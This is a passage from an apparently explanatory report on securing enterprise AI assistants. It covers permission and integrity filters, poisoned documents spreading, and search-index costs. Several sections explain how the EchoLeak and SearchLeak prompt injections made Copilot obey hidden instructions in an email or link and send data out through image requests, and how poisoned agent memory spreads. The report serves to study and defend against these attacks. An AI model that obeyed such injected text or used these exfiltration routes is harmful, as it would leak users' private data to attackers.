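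A simple model shows when such copying becomes dangerous. Let m be the average number of new documents that each poisoned document leads to, which is its expected exposure multiplied by the share of exposed people who save the claim in a document that others can search. If every copy has the same exposure as the original and m is below 1, the expected total number of poisoned documents is

1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m).

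If 48 people receive the false memo and 1% of them save its claim in a new document, m, the average number of new copies per document, is 0.48, and the expected total is about 1.9 documents, including the original. If 3% save it, m is 1.44 and each round of copying produces more documents than the last, on average. For a document that reaches only the 15 people in Legal, m would be 0.45 even at 3%, so the copying would probably die out. Small segments help contain the spread as long as the copies stay inside them, because one copy on a company-wide page can reach far more people than the original did.

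The director would probably copy the false figures into the planning paper but not the hidden instruction to Copilot to prefer them, so Copilot would treat the paper like any other document when weighing it against the genuine report. But the paper has an honest, senior author, which makes the false claim more believable and its origin harder to trace. If the saleswoman had also suppressed the citation, the director would not have known whom to ask.

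AI agents can speed up cascades because some save information without a person deciding to. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own work, describes how a poisoned entry in one agent's private memory can enter a shared memory and influence another agent that never encountered the original attack. If several departments use the shared memory, a group filter on the original documents does not block that route. The memory entries would need their own permissions, derived from their source documents.

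*MemoryDojo* (2026) measures how poisoned content spreads by recording, for every later session in which an agent retrieves poisoned memory, whether it retrieved the original entries, entries derived from them, or both. A company could apply the same distinction to documents. If most affected answers drew only on derived documents, deleting the original would do little, and the company would have to trace and correct every derived document.

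## Filtering by who wrote a document

Tracing and correcting derived documents starts only after people have received false answers. A company can also try to keep an attacker's text from influencing answers by filtering on who wrote a document as well as who may read it. A group filter can't do this because it admits any text the victims may read, including hostile text on a company-wide page or in an outside email. Microsoft (2025) notes that even a plain text file can carry a prompt injection.

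### Secrecy and integrity

A secrecy rule governs who may read a document, and an integrity rule governs whose writing may influence a decision or an answer. Computer scientists working on military systems in the 1970s wrote a formal model for each.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's model protects secrecy. Every user and every document has a level, and users may read only documents at or below their own level ("no reading up"). They also may not write to documents at a lower level, because that could carry secrets down. Kenneth Biba's model protects integrity, so a high level means that the content is trustworthy, and it reverses both rules. Users may read only documents at or above their own level ("no reading down"), and may not write to documents above it. If sec is the secrecy level and int the integrity level, the two reading rules are

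sec(u) ≥ sec(d) (Bell-LaPadula) and int(u) ≤ int(d) (Biba).

The two rules conflict over the contractor's report that turned up among the finance director's budget papers. Bell-LaPadula lets her read it because her secrecy level is higher than the report's. Biba forbids it because her decisions need reliable figures and the report has low integrity, since its author would profit from a larger budget. The company therefore needs separate labels for secrecy and integrity. If it used one ranking for both, Bell-LaPadula would require a reader's rank to be at least as high as the document's and Biba would require it to be no higher, so everyone could read only documents of exactly their own rank.

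Strict Biba would stop the finance director from doing her job. She can open the report herself and read it sceptically, since she knows who wrote it. The danger is that the assistant could present the contractor's figure as if Finance had calculated it, or obey an instruction hidden in the report. Biba also described a looser rule, the low-water mark, which lets users read anything but lowers their integrity level to that of the least trustworthy document they have read. Applied to an assistant, the rule is

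int(prompt) = the lowest int(d) among the chunks in the prompt,

and the software then limits what the assistant may do with that prompt. The rule that David C cites, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever supplied the text, follows the same logic.

### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

Researchers have twice shown that an outsider could steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot without bypassing any permission check on the victim's files. The first attack, EchoLeak, began with an email from outside the company. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the email contained instructions for the assistant and covered several everyday subjects, so that ordinary questions could retrieve it. When the employee later asked about one of those subjects, Copilot added the email to its prompt alongside the employee's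 own material. It then followed the instructions and put the most sensitive information from the prompt in its reply, formatted so that the employee's browser sent it to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

The attack could expose anything in Copilot's prompt, including the conversation so far and whatever the search had fetched from the victim's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats. Ravia's group, then called Aim Labs, told Microsoft about it in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists EchoLeak's severity as 9.3 out of 10 in its vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

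Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a second attack, which needed one click. The attacker sent a link that pointed to a genuine Microsoft address and contained instructions for Copilot. Opening it made Copilot search the victim's email, calendar and files, and an image request carried some of the results out before Copilot's safety check had processed the reply. Varonis, a data security company, says the attacker "inherits the victim's access". Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, rates the flaw critical but scores it 6.5, probably in part because the victim had to click. It states that Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw, that customers did not need to act, and that there was no known exploitation.

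Group filters didn't stop either attack because the victims were allowed to read everything Copilot retrieved, including, in EchoLeak, the hostile email in the victim's own mailbox. Correct groups would still have limited the loss. An attacker who reached one of the example company's contractors could get only that person's mail, chats and 2,000 documents, while the finance director's assistant could expose the budget. Microsoft recommends narrow permissions for this reason. It classes them as a deterministic defence, which guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whereas a probabilistic defence such as a detector only makes success less likely.

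In a blog post with the same title as Ravia's, the programmer Simon Willison attributes such thefts to the combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. Besides using detectors, Microsoft has concentrated on the third element by blocking known exit routes. It said in July 2025 that it responds to each report by looking for variants of the same weakness. Eleven months later, SearchLeak demonstrated a new way to send data out through an image. Blocking known routes does not guarantee protection against undiscovered ones, so there is a good case for also restricting which text gets into the prompt.

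### Trusted authors and protected pages

An integrity filter can be a second condition on the search. If W(d) is the set of accounts that may change document d, and T is the set of accounts that the company trusts on the subject, the search admits a chunk when

G(u) ∩ A(d) ≠ ∅ and W(d) ⊆ T.

One half admits a document if the user shares any of its groups, while the other excludes a document if any untrusted account can edit it. At the example company, a leave policy that only HR can edit would pass. A staff wiki page that all 1,000 people can edit would fail even if HR wrote it, because anyone could have changed it since. The company could instead check the edit history and admit the wiki page as long as only HR had edited it. That would exclude fewer documents, but the index would have to pick up every edit immediately.

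ACLs already record who may change each document, so the indexing program can copy that list onto the chunks along with the list of readers. Choosing T is harder, because someone has to decide whom the company trusts on pay, prices and site safety.

Restricting who can write to widely read sites requires no new search condition. If only ten people in the communications team can edit company-wide pages, the salesperson can't post the false memo on discounts there directly, and its reach stays at 20% unless someone else copies the claim. Mailboxes are harder to protect because anyone can write to them. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* reports that Microsoft offers a way to stop Copilot from processing external email, though this makes Copilot somewhat less useful. But Ravia says that, to his knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak. SOC Prime, a security vendor,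 doesn't say when the option became available or whether anyone tested it against the attack.

Neither measure would have stopped SearchLeak, because the hostile text arrived in a link, not in a stored document. An integrity check has to cover everything that enters the prompt, including text that the software treats as the user's question.

### Facts without instructions

A company that needs to keep low-trust text may let the assistant use it as a source of facts but not of instructions. Microsoft's Spotlighting marks outside text, for example by putting a special character between every two words, and tells the model never to obey anything in it. This defence is probabilistic because it depends on the model following that rule.

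Information-flow control enforces the limit in ordinary software instead. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* sets out three steps. The software labels every piece of data for integrity and confidentiality, passes the labels on to anything derived from that data, and checks them before the assistant acts. A result influenced by an untrusted input stays untrusted. For confidentiality, the label is a list of permitted readers, and a result derived from several documents gets only the readers they have in common:

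readers(r) = readers(d₁) ∩ readers(d₂).

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an assistant to answer his email. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. After the assistant reads both messages, its draft carries the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software won't send it to Marco on its own. This kind of label could also have protected the HR manager's summary of pay disputes, if the label had stayed with the text when she pasted it into another file. It would not have protected Maria Lind's salary, because everyone is allowed to read all three documents that revealed it.

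*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built on these principles. It keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. When the planner needs something from that text, a second, quarantined model reads it and answers in a fixed format. The quarantined model can't use any tools. If the finance director wants the total from the contractor's report, it can return one number, which leaves no room for an instruction to email the budget to someone. The number can still be false, so the method protects against hijacking much better than it protects against false information.

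Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public set of tasks for AI agents with attacks hidden in the data. With suitable policies, it stopped every prompt injection. Practical attacks succeeded when the policy checks were off, so the protection came from the checks, not from hiding the text. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the o1 reasoning model. With the checks off, its extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework for developers in May 2026 (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026), but its version for the GitHub Copilot command line is experimental and doesn't yet cover every tool.

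The guarantee depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's message is trustworthy, but SearchLeak broke that assumption by putting the attacker's words in place of the user's. Costa and colleagues also give a corporate database search as an example of a source that returns trusted data. By that standard, an employee's poisoned report in the company's own store would count as trusted.

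### Cordon-MAS

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, apply information-flow control to false claims as well as to instructions. Their rule is that the model that writes the final answer must never see untrusted text. After a search has returned ten documents, four agents (separate calls to a language model, each with its own task and limited access) handle them in turn:

1. The Extractor is the only agent that reads the documents. It turns them into claim cards, each with one factual statement and its source. "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes an entity (Coltsfoot), a relation (supports) and an object (sleep), without the persuasive wording.
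2. The Auditor compares the cards without access to the documents. For each claim c it estimates the support S(c), the share of claims about the same entity from other documents that agree with it, and the influence I(c), how much the answer changes if the claim is removed. It rejects the claim if the risk R(c) = I(c) × (1 − S(c)) is above 0.65.
3. The Gate decides whether the surviving claims are enough for an answer, too few, or in conflict.
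4. The Synthesizer writes the answer from the approved claims alone.

Suppose a salesperson asks which discounts need approval, and the search returns the false memo, the official discount policy and a manager's note that repeats the policy. No other document supports the memo's claim, so S = 0. If its influence is 0.8, the risk is 0.8, and the Auditor rejects it. One of the other two documents supports the policy's claim, so S = 0.5. At the same influence, the risk is 0.4, and the claim passes. But if the salesperson had no permission to read the manager's note, no other document would support the policy's claim, and the Auditor would reject it too, even though it is true. A narrow group filter can therefore make this kind of defence refuse more questions.

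Yu and colleagues tested Cordon-MAS on five public datasets with 50 questions each. Without a defence, 27.5% of answers endorsed the planted false claim. With Cordon-MAS, 2.1% did, compared with 14.3% for the best rival defence. In a smaller comparison on two of the datasets, telling an ordinary model to look for contradictions reduced the rate only from 34% to 24%. Sometimes that model's reasoning identified the contradiction, but its answer still endorsed the false claim.

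The results vary more than these averages suggest. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the attack's success rate against Cordon-MAS was 2% with one random sample and 26.5% with another. In a separate test of the components, removing the Gate increased the success rate from 6% to 29%, and removing the Auditor increased it to 41%. Even without the Auditor, the Synthesizer received no raw documents, so keeping hostile wording away from it was not enough to stop the attack. Most of the protection seems to come from checking claims against one another.

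That check can fail if the attacker plants several documents that agree, a tactic that got through the whole system in 63.3% of attempts. The agreement can also arise by accident if colleagues have already repeated the false memo in a budget paper and a newsletter, because the Auditor would count their honest copies as independent support. Yu and colleagues conclude that the Auditor needs evidence from outside the retrieved text, such as a record of each document's origin and authority. Cordon-MAS therefore needs to be combined with an author filter.

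The system also often declines to answer. When nobody had planted anything, it answered 60% of questions overall and only 40% on HotpotQA, where each question draws on two documents. It got 78–86% of its answers right, or about 49% of all questions. The undefended system answered everything and got 53% right and 47% wrong. Yu and colleagues reasonably prefer a refusal to an unnoticed error, since an employee who gets no answer can look elsewhere. But the tests used public question sets. In a company, many facts appear in only one file, and the Auditor would tend to reject them.

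### Insiders and stolen accounts

An author filter can't detect whether a trusted author is honest. The saleswoman in the ConfusedPilot experiment wrote about her own region, so a company that filtered by expertise would probably trust her on that subject. Documents written by someone who stole a trusted employee's password would also pass, since the filter checks the account, not the person using it.

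An outsider may not need a user's password to write under that user's name. Microsoft points out that an assistant with permission to send email can be tricked into sending harmful links to the victim's colleagues. The messages pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the victim's real account. If the same assistant can save documents, hostile text from an outside email could end up in a file with a trusted author. Information-flow control would prevent this if the assistant's files inherited the email's untrusted label, but the label would be lost if somebody copied the text by hand.

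A company can make such attacks harder by requiring a second person to approve changes to its most authoritative documents. An attacker would then need to control a second account or get the change past a careless reviewer. Requiring approval for every sales report would be impractical.

### Useful material that the filter excludes

Much of what a company needs to know comes from outsiders or from informal messages. Suppose a supplier emails the example company to say that a delivery will be three weeks late, and nobody has updated the official schedule. An assistant that searches only trusted documents will give the old date and link to the schedule, so the filter causes a false answer even without an attacker. The filter would also keep customer complaints, contractors' reports and engineers' chat messages about a fault out of the assistant's answers. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against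 jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* calls the choice between useful documents and safe ones a "fundamental trade-off".

Limiting what an assistant can do, instead of what it can read, keeps it more useful. The finance director's assistant could then summarise the contractor's report, with the contractor's name beside each figure, but would need her approval before emailing anyone or changing the budget file. How often she has to approve something depends on how often outside text gets into the prompt. If 5% of the chunks that a search returns are untrusted, and they are spread evenly, a prompt of 20 chunks contains at least one untrusted chunk 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Nearly two thirds of the actions she requests would need her approval, and Microsoft warns that people who have to approve too much become less vigilant.

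## The cost in speed, storage and complete answers

A group filter can also exclude useful documents, including some that the user is allowed to read. When the system removes forbidden results after the search, those results may already have displaced permitted ones. Engineers can prevent this by searching further, which takes time, or by keeping extra copies of the index, which takes storage. Even if the filter finds every permitted document, the user's answer draws on only part of the company's files.

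### The shortfall after post-filtering

Suppose the example company's assistant fetches the 10 best chunks for a contractor's question and then removes the forbidden ones. Contractors are allowed to read 2% of the store, or 8,000 chunks. If permission is unrelated to relevance, each fetched chunk has a 2% chance of being permitted, so an average of 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 chunks remain. In 82% of searches (0.98¹⁰), none remain, even though some of the 8,000 permitted chunks might answer the question.

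The usual remedy is to fetch more candidates than the model needs. To end up with k permitted chunks on average, the system has to fetch

k / s,

where s is the selectivity. For 10 chunks that comes to 10 / 0.02 = 500. Because 500 is only enough on average, almost half of all searches would still return fewer than 10, and the system would have to fetch nearly 800 to get 10 in 95% of searches. For a manager who may read 60% of the documents, about 17 are enough on average.

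Permission and relevance are often related, though. What matters then is the share of permitted chunks among those closest to the question, which can be far from 2%. With invented shares:

| Contractor's question | Permitted share near the question | Chunks to fetch for 10 permitted ones, on average |
|---|---|---|
| How do I claim overtime? | 40% | 25 |
| A question unrelated to permissions | 2% | 500 |
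| What will the company spend on site work next year? | 0.2% | 5,000 |

People probably ask mostly about their own work, which their own files cover, so the figure of 500 may be higher than is typical. The budget question requires more searching, but this gains little because the permitted chunks at the end of a list of 5,000 have little to do with the budget.

One filtered-search system, SIEVE, includes this relationship in its cost estimate. As Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, describe it, SIEVE multiplies the cost of a search by

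(N / n)^c,

where N is the number of vectors in the index, n is the number that pass the filter, and c depends on how the question and the filter are correlated. For the contractor, N / n is 50. The search costs 50 times as much if c is 1, but only about 7 times as much if c is 0.5.

Han and colleagues also tested the effect directly by drawing some of a user's questions from material the user may not read. They measured recall, the share of the ten best permitted results that the search found. For these questions, recall fell to between 0.90 and 0.93 with one shared index but stayed at 0.99 or higher with a separate index for each role.

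Arceo and Narsing found a much steeper loss. They fetched five times as many chunks as they needed, removed the forbidden ones, and measured recall for the top five:

| Chunks in the store | Recall |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

Nothing leaked at any store size, but users of the largest store received almost none of the documents they were entitled to. Store size alone can't explain this. If a user could read a third of the chunks and permission were unrelated to relevance, 25 candidates would include about eight permitted ones at any store size. Either the share a user could read must have shrunk as the store grew, or other departments' chunks must have outranked the user's own. Both can happen in a company, since a new department's files enlarge the store for everyone but few people can read them. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases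 that apply the filter during the search, which avoids the loss.

### Why forbidden chunks lengthen the search

Comparing a question with all 400,000 chunks gives exact results but is slow, so vector databases usually accept approximate ones. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2026), in *HONEYBEE*, use one of the most common indexes for this, the hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph. An HNSW index links each vector to a limited number of similar ones, often 16 or 32, and arranges the links in layers. The top layer has few vectors and long links, like a motorway map, while the bottom layer has every vector and short links. A search runs as follows:

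1. It enters at a vector on the top layer and moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the question, repeating this until no neighbour is closer.
2. It drops to the next layer and does the same, until it reaches the bottom.
3. On the bottom layer it keeps a queue of the best candidates so far, and examines the neighbours of each one in turn.
4. When the queue offers nothing better, it returns the k best vectors.

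A search with a longer queue explores more of the graph, so it finds more of the true best results but takes more time. Han and colleagues typically set the queue length to 5 to 10 times k.

The links between chunks ignore permissions, so a contractor's search must pass through many forbidden chunks to get from one permitted chunk to another. If contractors may read 2% of chunks, each chunk has 16 links, and permission is unrelated to similarity, then 72% of permitted chunks (0.98¹⁶) have no link to another permitted chunk. A search confined to permitted chunks would therefore usually stop at once. Instead, the engine follows links through forbidden chunks and discards those chunks later, so it needs a longer queue to finish with enough permitted ones.

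Han and colleagues express this as an inflation factor,

λ = N / n, rounded up,

where N is the number of vectors in the index and n the number that the user may read. If the search would normally use a queue of length L, the cost is

a log N + b λ L + c.

The first term is the time spent descending through the layers, the second is the time spent on the bottom layer, and c is a fixed overhead. Textbook analysis would also put a logarithm in the second term, for keeping the queue in order. The researchers left it out because comparing vectors takes nearly all the time. In their standard set-up, each step takes about 2,000 multiplications and additions but only about seven comparisons within the queue. The simpler formula also matched their measured times slightly better.

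They fitted the constants by timing searches on their own machine and obtained a = 0.0821 (with logarithms to base 2), b = 0.1159 and c = 2.311. Applied to the example company, with a normal queue of 100, the formula gives:

| User | Share of the store they may read | λ | Queue length | Cost compared with an index of only their own documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 2% | 50 | 5,000 | 39 times |
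| Accountant | 40% | 3 | 300 | 2.5 times |
| Manager | 60% | 2 | 200 | 1.8 times |

The size of the index hardly matters because the formula contains only its logarithm. If no chunks were forbidden, searching the whole store would take about 3% longer than searching the contractors' 8,000. Nearly all of the 39-fold difference comes from the forbidden chunks. The constants apply to one machine and one kind of vector, so the company's ratios would differ. The formula also gives the same search time for every question, whether or not the user's own files cover it.

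For users who may read little, a simpler method is to compare the question with every chunk they are allowed to see. For the contractors, this takes 8,000 comparisons and gives exact results, while walking the graph with a queue of 5,000, at 16 links per step, could take up to 80,000. Scanning the manager's chunks would take 240,000 comparisons, so the graph is the better choice there. Pre-filtering by scanning suits people who may read little, and post-filtering suits people who may read nearly everything. Han and colleagues call the cases in between an "unhappy middle".

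Some indexes are built for that middle range. ACORN changes HNSW so that the search follows only vectors that pass the filter. One version, ACORN-γ, gives each vector many more links when it builds the graph, so that permitted vectors stay connected. Another, ACORN-1, keeps a nearly ordinary graph and looks at neighbours of neighbours during the search. In the tests by Han and colleagues, ACORN-1 was among the fastest methods, partly because it missed most of the right results (its recall stayed below 0.40). ACORN-γ reached a recall of 0.94 to 0.97 but was usually slower.

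### One shared index or one for each role

A separate index for each role excludes forbidden chunks, so the search doesn't need a longer queue. However, duplicating documents across indexes takes more storage.

Suppose the example company has seven departments, each with 10,000 documents of its own, and another 30,000 documents that every employee may read. One shared index holds 100,000 documents. Seven department indexes hold 40,000 each, or 280,000 in total, which is 2.8 times as many. The whole increase comes from copying the shared documents into every index, so the more documents a company shares, the more extra storage separate indexes need.

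Han and colleagues found that an index for each role took between 5.3 and 15.1 times the storage of a shared index in their three test collections, which had 64 to 87 roles. These figures are for searches that use one role at a time. A person with several roles would need either several searches, with the results merged, or an index for that exact combination. Zhong and colleagues found that, with 1,000 users who could hold several roles, one index per combination took 75 to 408 times the storage of a shared index and was less than twice as fast as one index per role.

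The extra copies matter because these indexes usually sit in memory, which costs more than disk. Zhong and colleagues stored each vector once and had every index point to it. This cut memory use from more than 6 times that of a shared index to about 3 times, but searches took roughly three times as long because the machine had to fetch the links and the vectors from different places.

### HoneyBee: copying only where it pays

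HoneyBee, the system that Zhong and colleagues built, looks for a compromise between the two extremes. It starts with one index for everything and splits it step by step:

1. It picks the largest index that serves more than one role.
2. It estimates, for each role in that index, how much faster searches would become if the role moved to a new index, and how much storage the duplicated documents would take.
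3. It moves the role with the greatest gain for each unit of storage.
4. It repeats this until it has used up the storage budget.

A table then records which indexes to search for each user. When a new employee joins an existing role, only this table changes.

HoneyBee never divides one role's documents between indexes, because search time grows with the logarithm of index size. Searching two indexes of sizes A and B takes time proportional to log A + log B, or log(A × B), which is usually more than searching one index that contains both sets. HoneyBee also adjusts the queue length to the share of permitted documents. In its formula, recall grows in proportion to the queue length until the queue approaches k / s, the same quantity as in the shortfall calculation.

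The main tests used a million paragraphs from Wikipedia, 1,000 invented users and 100 roles, in the PostgreSQL database. Zhong and colleagues compared HoneyBee with row-level security on one shared index, which in their set-up removes forbidden results after the vector search. They required a recall of 0.95 from both and generated permissions in four patterns:

| Pattern of permissions | Average share readable | Storage for one index per role | HoneyBee compared with the shared index |
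|---|---|---|---|
| Company hierarchy, one role each | 3.6% | 3.5 times | 6 times faster with 1.4 times the storage |
| Two-layer roles, up to 3 each | 12.8% | 7 times | About twice as fast with 3 times the storage |
| Random | 5.4% | 3.8 times | 1.3 times faster with 1.9 times the storage |
| Two-layer roles, up to 9 each | 28.5% | 7 times | Little room to improve |

HoneyBee's best result depends on an organisation in which most documents each belong to a single branch, because it can then give a branch its own index and duplicate only the documents that branches share. Random permissions create no such groups to split the index by. In the last row, people hold so many roles that they are allowed to read much of the store, so the shared index is nearly as fast as a separate index for each role.

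HoneyBee's gain also grows with the number of results. For 100 chunks instead of 10, it was 13.5 times faster than the shared index and used 1.24 times the storage. The shared index needed a queue of more than 3,000 to maintain its recall, close to the k / s estimate of about 2,800 (100 / 0.036). Many databases limit the queue to about 1,000. A contractor at the example company who needs 20 chunks would already reach that limit on average, so a plain post-filter would miss some of the permitted chunks.

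HoneyBee also works with newer kinds of index. With an ACORN index inside each partition, it ran about 3.5 times faster than a single ACORN index and used 1.2 times the storage.

### Finer divisions

Han and colleagues consider HoneyBee's rule of keeping a role's documents together too coarse. Their system, VEDA, first sorts the vectors into blocks by exactly which roles may read them. It can then copy a block into another index, which uses extra storage but adds no forbidden vectors for the roles concerned. It can also merge two blocks without using extra storage, though this mixes in vectors that some roles may not read. VEDA chooses the copies and merges that save the most search time within a storage budget. It builds no graph for blocks smaller than about 3,000 vectors, because scanning them is faster.

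VEDA first searches the blocks and indexes that contain only permitted vectors. It then searches the mixed indexes with a normal queue, and lengthens the queue only if an index might hold a vector closer than the tenth-best found so far. In at least two thirds of visits to mixed indexes, VEDA did not lengthen the queue.

The researchers compared the designs on a million image vectors and two text collections. With a queue of 100, the average numbers of searches per second were:

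| Design | Storage | Images (1 million vectors) | Text (2 million) | Book reviews (212,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared index, post-filtered | 1 times | 24 | 5 | 33 |
| HoneyBee | 1.1 times | 163 | 60 | 373 |
| VEDA | 1.1 times | 2,024 | 3,010 | 3,158 |
| One index per role | 5.3 to 15.1 times | 5,766 | 5,788 | 3,050 |

These figures independently support HoneyBee's claim, since it was again 7 to 13 times as fast as the shared index. VEDA did far better in the same storage, but the comparison puts HoneyBee at a disadvantage, because it produced its best results with more storage. HoneyBee also took much longer to prepare. It spent 78 minutes planning the division of the image vectors, while a quicker version of VEDA took about two seconds and gave nearly the same speed. A company that reorganises often would notice the difference in preparation time more than the difference in search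 speed.

The advantage shrinks for people with broad access. When Han and colleagues simulated users who combined several roles, they kept an extra index of the whole store and used it for users who could read more than 80% of the store. In one of these tests, ACORN-γ, which uses a single index, answered 3,056 searches a second against VEDA's 2,065. Search designs tuned for narrow roles therefore offer little benefit to a chief executive, whose assistant can search the whole store with few forbidden results to discard.

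Neither HoneyBee nor VEDA used a real company's permissions. HoneyBee generated its permissions in three ways, and VEDA used a public benchmark of organisational roles with invented block sizes. The results depend so heavily on the pattern of permissions that a company would have to measure its own ACLs before choosing.

### How long the user waits

An employee might not notice the very large differences in the table. If the test machine handled one search at a time, the shared index took about 41 milliseconds for the images and 220 milliseconds for the larger text collection. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, a commercial model took 3 to 7 seconds to write its answer, so the shared index would add a few per cent to the wait.

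Arceo and Narsing measured the rest of the permission check at about 19 milliseconds. Confirming the user's identity with a separate server took about 14, finding the right store about 5, and evaluating the access rule less than 1. Adding the department condition raised the median search time on their own graphics processor from 283.9 to 289.4 milliseconds.

The paper also concludes that the gate doesn't reduce the number of requests the system can handle, but its measurements don't show this clearly. With 25 requests at once, the client-side version handled 5.4 a second without the gate and 4.2 with it, while the server-side version handled 2.2 without and 2.6 with. A gate can't make a server faster, so most of the variation probably comes from the outside model service. Running the searches and model calls on the server, which is the safer arrangement, slowed the system much more than the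 gate did, adding about three seconds to each answer and halving the number of requests it could handle at busy times.

Slow searches are a bigger problem for the company's hardware capacity than for any one user. If an assistant splits each question into three searches, a shared index that handles five searches a second can serve fewer than two questions a second. A company with thousands of employees would have to buy more machines or choose a faster index.

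### Partial answers

A better index stops the search from missing documents the user is permitted to see. A correct filter still leaves out the forbidden ones, so the answer may be incomplete without the user knowing.

Suppose a salesperson asks how many complaints the example company received last quarter. The Sales log lists 40, and Legal holds files on 12 others that only Legal may read. The assistant answers 40, though the correct total is 52, even if the filter works and the model reports its source correctly. Questions about totals or the latest version of something are vulnerable in this way, and questions about whether something exists may be the worst affected. If the salesperson asks whether any customer has threatened to sue, and only Legal's files mention it, the search finds nothing and the assistant may say no.

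Access limits are more likely to leave an answer incomplete when the question needs several documents. If a manager may read 60% of the store and an answer needs three documents, the chance that the manager may read all three is 0.6³, or about 22%, assuming that the permissions are independent. Related documents often share an access-control list, so the real chance is higher, but it is closer to 22% for questions that cross departments.

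When information was missing in the Dungeons & Dragons test by Lorenzo and colleagues, the model sometimes refused a question the user was entitled to have answered, and sometimes answered from its training instead.

Yu and colleagues' undefended system answered every question, often wrongly, while Cordon-MAS declined many because it first checked whether it had enough evidence. A separate check of this kind can therefore turn many wrong answers into refusals. The tests had no permission filter, so they can't show how often a model answers wrongly because a filter has removed evidence.

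Such a check would not have helped the salesperson, because the Sales log looks complete and doesn't mention Legal's files. A model can recognise a gap only if the permitted text reveals one, for example when a contractor's handbook says that the budget forecast sets next year's rates.

If the assistant announced each omission, it would reveal that hidden files exist. A fixed notice on every answer, saying that it draws only on documents the user may read, avoids this because it is the same for every question. People will probably stop reading it, though, so the assistant could give a stronger version for questions about totals or absences, as long as it identifies them by their wording and not by the hidden results. For the complaints question, it might say that the Sales log lists 40, which is true, instead of saying that the company received 40.

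### Different answers to the same question

Two colleagues with different permissions can ask the same question and get different answers. For example, a salesperson might be told of 40 complaints in a quarter, while a lawyer with access to more files is told of 52. Neither can easily find out why the numbers differ. The lawyer's answer links to files that the salesperson can't open, and the lawyer may not be allowed to explain what they contain.

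Support staff face the same problem. When an employee reports a wrong answer, a technician who repeats the question under another account may get a correct one. The technician needs a log of which chunks entered the employee's prompt and permission to read those chunks. Letting technicians read everything creates the kind of broad account that the filters were meant to avoid.

Segmentation may also improve answers to ordinary questions about a person's own work, because forbidden chunks are often irrelevant to the person asking and removing them can make room for better ones. An engineer who asks about "the release process" probably wants the engineering procedure, not Legal's procedure for releasing contracts. In a benchmark where Arceo and Narsing made the departments' documents very similar, filtering raised the share of useful chunks among the top five from 20% to 43% and put a useful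 chunk first in every list.

### Summaries that can't be shared

Companies often want an assistant to write one document for many readers, such as a weekly project summary. Only people who may read all of the summary's sources should receive it, which is the rule that information-flow control applies. If the summary uses one Finance file and one Legal file, perhaps only the chief executive at the example company may read both, so only the chief executive could receive a summary meant for the project team.

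The company could write the summary only from documents that the whole team may read. If the team includes a contractor, that leaves at most 2,000 of the 100,000 documents, which makes the summary worse for everyone else. It could instead generate a version for each reader, but the versions would differ, and the team could no longer assume that everyone had read the same thing. Or someone with access to all the files could check the summary and approve it for the wider group. This takes some of that person's time each week, but it keeps a single text and makes one named person responsible for releasing the information.

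Caching answers raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the cache has to respect permissions too. One model call may still be enough for everyone who asks about travel expenses, since their documents all give the same answer, but a question about the state of a project may need a new answer for almost every combination of groups. Zhong and colleagues show how quickly such combinations multiply.

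### Restricted SharePoint Search

Microsoft's Restricted SharePoint Search setting limits organisation-wide search and Copilot, for all users, to a maximum of 100 SharePoint sites chosen by an administrator. Existing permissions still apply within those sites. People can also still find some material from elsewhere, such as their own OneDrive files, files colleagues have shared with them directly, and files they have recently opened. The setting is off by default.

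Microsoft intends it as a temporary measure for companies that want to use Copilot before they have reviewed their permissions. In the sketch about Brenda, it would keep Copilot from bringing up the restructuring file when she asked for help with her goals, provided the file sat on a badly protected site outside the 100 and nobody had shared it with her. But the ACL would be unchanged, so anyone with the file's address could still open it.

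According to Microsoft's documentation, this setting gives Copilot less information to refer to, which can make its answers less accurate and less complete, and it also affects ordinary search for employees who don't use Copilot. Unlike a group filter, which removes only what a particular person may not read, the setting also removes documents that the person may read and needs. If the 100 sites held 30,000 of the example company's documents, an accountant who may read 40,000 would lose at least 10,000 of them from the search, apart from those that the exceptions bring back.

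Because of the exceptions, results depend on each person's history. An engineer who opened a design file last week can ask Copilot about it, while a new colleague with the same permissions may get no answer. The new colleague probably needs the assistant more, since people who already know where a file is can open it themselves.

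## The work of keeping groups and permissions correct

Microsoft intends Restricted SharePoint Search to last only until a company has reviewed its permissions. But one review isn't enough, because people change jobs, start projects and share files every week. Any of these can make a group or an ACL wrong, and the filter then enforces the wrong rule.

### The recurring tasks

At the example company, the work consists of six tasks:

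| Task | When it comes up | What happens if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Define groups and segments | A department splits or a project starts | The filter enforces last year's organisation chart |
| Assign people to them | Someone joins or changes jobs | New staff find too little, and people who moved keep their old access |
| Set permissions on documents | Someone creates, moves or shares a file | The file takes on its folder's permissions, right or wrong |
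| Review access | Every few months or every year | Old entries accumulate |
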